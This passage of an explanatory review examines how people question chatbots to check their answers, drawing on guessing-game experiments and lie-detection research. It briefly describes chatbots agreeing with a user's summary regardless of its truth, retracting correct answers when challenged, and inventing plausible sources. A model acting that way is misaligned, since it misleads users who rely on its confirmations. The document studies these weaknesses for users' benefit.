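People's questions gained about two thirds of the maximum. They were better than those of the two weaker models and worse than GPT-5's, which is itself no longer among the strongest models. (The comparison isn't quite even, since the models had GPT-5 as their spotter while people had each other.)

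The program in the last row asked no questions and always fired at the tile most likely to hold a ship. It scored the same as people who asked about eight questions per game. People's questions were fairly informative, so people must have lost much of the benefit by aiming less well than the program. The weaker models had the same problem. When a program picked the best of up to ten questions that Llama-4-Scout suggested, the information gain nearly doubled, but the targeting score rose only from 0.367 to 0.393. When Llama asked its own questions and the program worked out where to fire, the score rose to 0.685.

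Someone questioning a chatbot needs to revise their estimate of how likely its answer is to be right by the correct amount after each reply. Better questions will help little if the person can't do this.

### Questions that confirm what the player already knows

Testoni and colleagues studied a much larger collection of games, in which one player secretly knows which object in a photograph is the target and the other has to identify it by asking yes/no questions. They analysed about 19,000 games in which the questioner succeeded. They used a computer model to track which objects were still possible after each reply, and it was about as accurate at this as human volunteers.

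While more than one object was still possible, about a quarter of people's questions could not have ruled any out. A simulated player that divided the remaining objects at random gained more information per question, on average, than people did. Once only one object was left, people usually asked one more question anyway. In one game, the questioner established that the object was a clock without the word "train" above it, then asked whether it had "station" written above it.

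Testoni and colleagues suggest that these questions serve a purpose that the measure doesn't capture. Some seemingly useless opening questions, such as "Is it an animal?" when every object in the picture is an animal, may establish that both players are looking at the same things. The question at the end lets the player double-check before making the only guess the game allows. The measure is calculated as if every reply were right and the questioner had understood it. If a reply could be wrong or misunderstood, a confirming question does provide some information.

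Asking questions to confirm one's understanding is sensible when the other person knows the answer and the main risk is a misunderstanding. It works less well with a chatbot that may be wrong. A user who summarizes the chatbot's answer and asks whether they have understood it correctly will probably get a "yes" whether or not the answer is true.

### Positive tests

People also tend to test an idea by looking at cases where they expect it to hold. The classic demonstration is Wason's *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960). Wason told students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each set, he told them whether it fitted the rule. Many suspected a rule such as "numbers that go up by two" and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. These always fitted, because the actual rule was any three numbers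 in increasing order. Only 6 of the 29 students found it without first announcing a wrong rule.

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, called this the positive test strategy and argued that it is often reasonable. A positive test can prove an idea wrong, so it is not the same as an attempt to confirm the idea. The strategy failed Wason's students because their rule was too narrow. Every set of numbers that goes up by two is also in increasing order, so only a set that broke their rule, such as 1, 2, 10, could have exposed the mistake.

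Positive tests work well when the property being tested for is rare. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 kinds of mushroom in a region are poisonous, and a rule of thumb labels 100 kinds as poisonous, 80 of them correctly. Checking a kind labeled poisonous has a 20% chance of finding an error, while checking one labeled safe has only about a 2% chance (20 in 900). But mistaking a poisonous mushroom for a safe one could kill someone, so the more efficient test isn't necessarily the one to choose.

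Whether a positive test can catch a chatbot's mistake also depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a chatbot says that only mammals give birth to live young. The user asks whether whales do, then whether bats do, and gets a correct "yes" both times. These replies would be the same whether or not the claim was true. To find the mistake, the user would have to ask about animals that aren't mammals, such as snakes and sharks, some of which also bear live young.

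Suppose the chatbot says that every year divisible by four is a leap year. This rule is too broad, so only a positive test (asking about a year the rule counts as a leap year) can expose the error. Most positive tests won't, because only three of the 100 years divisible by four in each 400-year cycle are not leap years. The user has to ask about a year like 1900, and someone who knows to do that probably already knows the correct rule.

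In conversation, a positive test is often a question about whether the user's own idea could be right. Some participants in the Oxford medical trial, for example, asked whether their symptoms could be related to stress. A chatbot can truthfully answer "yes" for many symptoms, so the user learns almost nothing about the cause. If the user instead asks what else could explain the symptoms, and what would distinguish those causes from stress, the chatbot may mention something that doesn't fit the stress explanation.

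### Which measure of usefulness people follow

In Nelson and colleagues' plankton experiment, looking at the claw gave more information, but only looking at the eye could improve the viewer's chance of guessing correctly, which is called probability gain. People who had learned the odds by classifying many specimens, with feedback on each, tended to look at the eye, so they were following probability gain. People who read the same odds as written statistics behaved differently.

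The Battleship results point the same way. Of the 45 people who ranked questions, 36 made choices that expected savings predicted better than information gain did. The two measures can differ because a question such as how many tiles the ships cover in total rules out many boards but hardly helps a player colour in the tiles. However, Rothe and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which people could only uncover single tiles, and information gain fitted those choices better. People seem to follow different measures in different settings, but they often prefer questions that help with the task when they can see what it requires.

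A chatbot user wants to know whether to accept an answer, so probability gain is usually the right measure for them too. But they seldom get the kind of feedback people got in the plankton experiment, so they have little chance to learn which of their questions help.

### Knowing enough to ask

Battleship players know all the rules before they start, but a person asking about an unfamiliar subject may not know enough to see what is missing. In *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough to Know What Is Not Known*, Miyake and Norman (1979) had people learn to use a computer text editor from either an easy or a difficult manual. Beginners asked more questions about the easy manual, while people with some training asked more about the difficult one. The beginners given the difficult manual had the most to ask about, but they didn't understand enough to form questions.

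This may also be why participants in the *ChatBench* pilots asked so little about the hardest maths problems. If so, people ask a model the fewest questions about the subjects where they most depend on it, and the number of questions they ask is a poor measure of how well they understand the answer.

Research on tutoring also suggests that the number of questions matters less than their quality. In *Question Asking During Tutoring* (1994), Graesser and Person found that students asked far more questions with a tutor than in a classroom. Students' achievement was related to the quality of their questions, at least once they had some experience of tutoring, but not to the number they asked. Graesser and Person counted "why", "how" and "what if" questions as deep, and "who", "what", "when" and "where" questions as shallow. The correlation doesn't show that deep questions cause learning, since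 better students may simply ask better questions. But Liquin and Gureckis cite classroom studies in which students' questions and problem solving improved after teachers showed them good examples, so people can learn to ask better questions.

A question that is good for learning can be bad for checking an answer. A tutor who explains why something is true usually knows that it is, but a chatbot asked "why?" can also give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. In Kim's experiment, explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. "Where does that figure come from?" is a shallow question by Graesser and Person's standard, but the reply may lead to something the user can check.

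### From games to chatbots

These games are much simpler than a conversation with a chatbot. The answerer is supposed to tell the truth, the player knows every possibility in advance, and each reply is a word, a number or a coordinate. A lay user asking a model for legal advice can't list the ways the advice might be wrong, and the reply may mix correct statements with mistakes. Rothe and colleagues acknowledge that their calculations assume a reliable answerer who knows everything, and that many real situations are less predictable.

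The finding that people struggle to invent good questions probably carries over to chatbots, since having more possibilities to consider should make the search harder. The finding that people recognise good questions is less likely to carry over. In Battleship, anyone who understands the rules can work out roughly what each reply would rule out, but judging a question for a chatbot also requires knowing something about how the model tends to respond. For example, a user can't tell from the wording of "Are you sure?" how little the reply may reveal.

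Even in the game Collaborative Battleship, human spotters answered about 7% of questions wrongly, and sometimes the players understood a question differently. One captain asked whether there was a ship "on or before c6 or d6". The spotter said "yes" because of a ship in row A, but the captain fired repeatedly at rows C and D, missed, and accused the spotter of lying. The captain could at least tell from the misses that something was wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax rule usually has no such test, and may not discover a misunderstanding until much later.

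The games may also understate how well people ask questions, because people have far more practice at asking for advice than at finding hidden rectangles in Battleship. A chatbot user can also go beyond yes-or-no questions and ask what information the model needs or which of its assumptions is least certain. But these requests only help if the model answers them well, and the games don't measure how often it would.

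### Recovering from a poor first question

A more serious objection is that people don't need a perfect first question in a free conversation, because they can ask another. If their questions gain two thirds of the maximum information, as they did in Collaborative Battleship, they need roughly three questions where an ideal questioner needs two. With a chatbot, the extra question takes a few seconds. Questioners in the picture game identified the right object in 85% of games, even though many of their questions ruled nothing out.

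People also build on earlier replies. In Grand and colleagues' games, 23% of the questions made no sense without the earlier conversation. One captain started with a vague question about whether any horizontal ships were left, then asked whether "it" was in row C or E, and then asked more precisely whether it touched one of two particular tiles. Pairs who asked more questions also tended to score higher, although better players may just ask more questions.

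People can recover from a poor first question only if they notice that it failed. In a game this is easy, because the player can see that several objects or tiles are still possible. A chatbot, however, may answer a poor question with a fluent reply that looks complete, and nothing shows the user that a different question would have revealed more.

The most direct evidence comes from a small sample of medical conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely. In more than half of the conversations that began with important information missing, the participant never added more symptoms, though they could send as many messages as they liked.

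## Questioning people who may be lying or mistaken

The guessing games rely on a truthful answerer. Psychologists have also spent decades studying how people judge speakers who may be lying. Their findings apply to chatbots only by analogy, because the speakers in these experiments knew the truth and some chose to hide it.

### How well people judge without help

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled research from 206 documents, in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 speakers were lying. In a typical study, 41 people judged 16 statements of about a minute each. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

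People correctly judged whether a statement was true or a lie 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, and their average d′ was only 0.24. The people who questioned GPT-3.5 in Recchia's first experiment did better, with a d′ of about 0.6.

Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others with relevant experience were no better than anyone else at judging the same statements. People who read a transcript did about as well as those who could see and hear the speaker, and better than those who saw silent video. People who question a model through a chat window may therefore lose little by having only text.

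Timothy Levine, in *Deception and Deception Detection*, argues that truth bias, the tendency to believe others, makes sense in daily life because most statements are honest. The rule for beating deference supports his argument. Bond and DePaulo's judges rejected lies only about 1.2 times as often as truths, so they would do better to believe everything once more than about 55% of statements are true. If 90% were true, their judgments would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 90% if they believed everything.

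Being more suspicious doesn't solve the problem of telling lies from true statements. In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to reject more true statements. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* cites similar evidence that people with more trusting personalities believed more statements but were no less accurate.

Most of these judges had to decide immediately and could not look for further evidence. Judges who talked to the speaker judged 65% of statements to be true, compared with 56% for judges who watched someone else's conversation. In controlled comparisons, talking to the speaker did not make judges significantly better at telling lies from truths.

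### The probing effect

Questioning speakers can make them seem more honest without making judges more accurate, even though follow-up questions produce more information. Levine and McCornack (2001) describe earlier experiments with this result in *Behavioral Adaptation, Confidence, and Heuristic-Based Explanations of the Probing Effect*. The correlation between questioning and perceived honesty was 0.22 in one experiment and 0.57 in another. It appeared whether or not the speaker was lying, and even among people who only watched the questioning.

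One explanation is that speakers who face questions sense suspicion and change their behaviour to look honest. Levine and McCornack objected that most of the changes researchers had recorded, such as more pauses and speech errors, should have made speakers look less honest. Defenders of the explanation had already replied to this argument in 1996, in *Behavioral adaptation in deceptive transactions fact or fiction*.

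To test the explanation, Levine and McCornack filmed students defending their answers to an attitude questionnaire. Some answers were false because the researchers had changed them and told the students to defend the new ones. After each answer, an interviewer asked the student to say a little more. The researchers then made four versions of the tape. The first kept this neutral question, the second replaced it with a friendly one, and the third replaced it with a sceptical one that began "I don't think you really circled that". The fourth cut the question and joined the two parts of the reply.

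Each of the 337 viewers saw one version, and the eight speakers and their replies were the same in every version. Viewers rated the speakers as more honest when they heard a question, so the effect doesn't require a change in the speaker's behaviour. The results also counted against the explanation that questioning makes people more confident in their judgment and therefore more trusting.

Levine and McCornack's third explanation is that people follow a rule of thumb that someone who has been questioned is more believable. The results of their third study, with 143 people, fitted this explanation, but those of their second, with 136, were ambiguous, so the evidence for the cause of the effect is weaker than the evidence that the effect exists.

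### Questions about checkable facts

In six experiments, *Diagnostic Utility* (Levine, Blair and Clare, 2014) found that judges' accuracy depends on what the interviewer asks. Both students and experienced judges were right more than 70% of the time with useful questions, but even federal investigators did worse than chance with other questions.

Buckley and Fränz (2016), in *Deception Detection*, repeated the sixth experiment with 52 military officers from 23 countries. The tapes showed students who had played a trivia game with a partner and had a chance to cheat when the experimenter left the room. All of them denied cheating, but half were lying. The interviewer used one of three sets of questions:

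- The first set included whether the game was difficult, how the student explained their success, and "Why should I believe you?"
- The second added questions about the student's experience of trivia games and what their partner would say.
- The third asked for a detailed account of the game, which answers the student got right, how they had known each one, and what their partner would say about cheating.

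The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| Judges | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, non-experts | 39 | 67 | 73 |
| Original experiment, experts | 29 | 64 | 72 |
| Officers with no interviewing experience | 37 | 53 | 66 |
| Officers who had interviewed people as part of their job | 35 | 57 | 73 |

The third set probably worked because an honest student can remember how they knew an answer, while a cheat has to invent an explanation. The partner can also contradict a false story. Non-experts benefited about as much as experts, although they only watched and didn't choose any of the questions.

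Buckley and Fränz used the original tapes in their replication, so the officers' results show that other judges react to these tapes in the same way, but not that the questions would work as well with other speakers. The choice of speakers matters because each set of questions had only four, so one unusually convincing liar could lower a score by up to 25 points. The original paper's other experiments are better evidence that the questions would work with other speakers.

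In a separate study, *Expertise in Deception Detection Involves Actively Prompting Diagnostic Information* (Levine, Clare and colleagues, 2014), an expert questioned 33 people and judged every one correctly. The interviewees had taken a difficult quiz in pairs, with cash prizes for correct answers (Jarrett, 2014, *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic*). When 136 students watched recordings of the interviews, they were right 79% of the time. Their high score suggests that much of the expert's advantage came from the questions rather than a special ability to read people. But the study covered only one expert and one kind of cheating.

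### Holding back evidence

An interviewer can test whether someone is lying by holding back evidence until the person has given their account. Researchers call this the strategic use of evidence. Suppose the police have found a man's fingerprints on a stolen briefcase. If they tell him at the start, he can say that he moved it to reach a chair. If they first ask what he did in the room, he may say he never went near the briefcase, which the fingerprints contradict. An innocent man would have less reason to leave out that he had moved it.

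In *Detecting Deception Via Strategic Disclosure of Evidence*, 116 observers judged whether 58 suspects were lying. They were right 61.7% of the time when the interviewer revealed the evidence late and 42.9% when the interviewer revealed it early. The 19-point gap overstates how well late disclosure worked, because observers scored below 50% with early disclosure. Late disclosure mainly helped them identify lies, which they did 67.6% of the time.

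Training interviewers may have a larger effect. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025), a review of the technique, reports that police trainees who had learned it were right 85.4% of the time, compared with 56.1% for those who hadn't.

*A meta-analytic review of the timing for disclosing evidence when interviewing suspects* (2021) found that guilty suspects contradicted the evidence more often than innocent ones, and did so more when the interviewer revealed it late or gradually rather than early. But smaller studies seemed to report larger effects, so the true benefit may be smaller than the average.

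### Unexpected questions

Liars often prepare answers to the questions they expect, so CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, advises investigators to ask about things a liar is unlikely to have rehearsed. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, researchers interviewed pairs of people who had eaten lunch together or were only pretending they had, questioning each person separately. The researchers asked where things were in the restaurant and when events had happened, and had each person draw the restaurant's layout. By comparing the two people's responses, the researchers could correctly classify up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers.

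This shows that the responses contained useful information, but not that an interviewer would notice it. Vrij, Fisher and Blank (2017), in *A cognitive approach to lie detection*, pooled studies of unexpected questions and related techniques and found an accuracy of 71%, compared with 56% for ordinary interviews. *A critical look at meta-analytic evidence for the cognitive approach* re-examined the data and found a much smaller advantage. The original average had combined people's judgments, which were right 62% of the time, with statistical classifications of the transcripts, which were right 78% of the time.

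Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, tested people's judgments directly. Sixty students walked across a campus to collect some boxes, and another sixty pretended to have done so. Ten trained interviewers each questioned twelve students. The first five questions were always the same. The last five were either more expected questions, questions about how the student had planned the task, or questions about place and time, such as where the boxes were in relation to the door. Later, 111 visitors to a university open day each read six transcripts of the last five questions and replies.

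| Judges and questions | Truth-tellers believed | Liars believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewers, expected | 75% | 80% | −0.2 |
| Interviewers, planning | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Interviewers, place and time | 75% | 45% | 0.8 |
| Readers, expected | 60% | 57% | 0.1 |
| Readers, planning | 58% | 42% | 0.4 |
| Readers, place and time | 67% | 30% | 1.0 |

Parkhouse and Ormerod conclude that unexpected questions did not help the interviewers and that the benefit seems limited to people who read and judge the interview afterwards. Their figures don't clearly support that limit. With questions about place and time, interviewers were right in 65% of cases and readers in 68%. The interviewers' result was not statistically significant, but it came from only 40 interviews, while the readers made 222 judgments.

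Liars and truth-tellers in the experiment both found unexpected questions harder, by about the same amount. This also casts doubt on the usual explanation, that such questions are harder only for liars.

Mac Giolla and Luke (2020), in *Does the cognitive approach to lie detection improve the accuracy of human observers?*, pooled the studies of human judges and found an average accuracy of 60%, or 55% after a correction for unpublished results. Judges who knew which signs to look for were right 76% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. Good questions may therefore do little for people who don't know what to look for in the replies, though Mac Giolla and Luke warn that the studies varied widely and that few tested how liars might counter the approach.

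### How far the analogy with chatbots goes

The probing effect could plausibly carry over to chatbots, because it doesn't depend on anything the speaker does. A user might trust an answer more after asking about it, even if the reply added no evidence. Jones and colleagues' comparison of conversations with answer-only hints is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. A more direct test would show lay users the same chatbot text with and without a question in the middle. None of the lie-detection experiments described here used a machine as the speaker, and people may not apply the same rule of thumb to machines.

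Questioning people about facts is a method that only partly works on chatbots. A student who cheated struggles to give details because they have no memory of working out the answer, but a chatbot can supply details whether or not it worked out the answer. The same problem affects looking for checkable details, a method used to judge people's statements. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements* (2021) pooled studies of this method and found support for its main prediction, that truth-tellers give more checkable details. But a chatbot can invent names and sources, so the number of such details is a poor guide to whether its answer is right, and the user has to check them.

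Checking what someone says is harder if you don't know the subject. Social Science Space, summarising Levine's work, describes a study in which students' accuracy rose from near chance to 69% when the interviews were about issues on their own campus.

Holding back a known fact can work even when nobody is lying, as it did for one participant in the Oxford medical trial. But the police technique also exploits a guilty suspect's attempts to avoid incriminating facts, and a chatbot that is merely mistaken makes no such attempts. The user also needs to know a relevant fact independently of the chatbot.

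Unexpected questions are usually meant to catch liars who have rehearsed a cover story, so the case for them mostly doesn't apply to a mistaken chatbot, which hasn't rehearsed one. Comparing two separate accounts, as in the restaurant study, is closer to asking a model again in a new conversation, where it has no memory of its first reply. In one way this is a better test than asking a person twice, because a person can remember a lie and repeat it. But a model's false beliefs carry over between conversations, so it can give the same wrong answer again, whereas two people who invent a lunch have no shared memory of the room to keep their accounts consistent.

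A chatbot also shows no nervousness, but this matters little because nervous behaviour often misleads people trying to spot lies. Brennen and Magnussen (2022) point out that researchers have found no simple verbal sign of lying that people can detect either. They recommend looking for statements that contradict the evidence or something the speaker said earlier. This can work even when the speaker doesn't intend to deceive, so it could also expose a chatbot's mistakes.

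A fact-checker can catch both lies and honest mistakes, but judging a speaker's sincerity can't catch the mistakes. As *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* notes, a false statement is not a lie if the speaker believes it, so even a perfect lie detector would miss it.

According to Levine, most lies in everyday life are discovered afterwards, through evidence or a confession. A student who confesses to cheating knows whether they cheated, but a chatbot that admits a mistake when challenged may have been right the first time. Its admission is therefore much weaker evidence than a person's confession.
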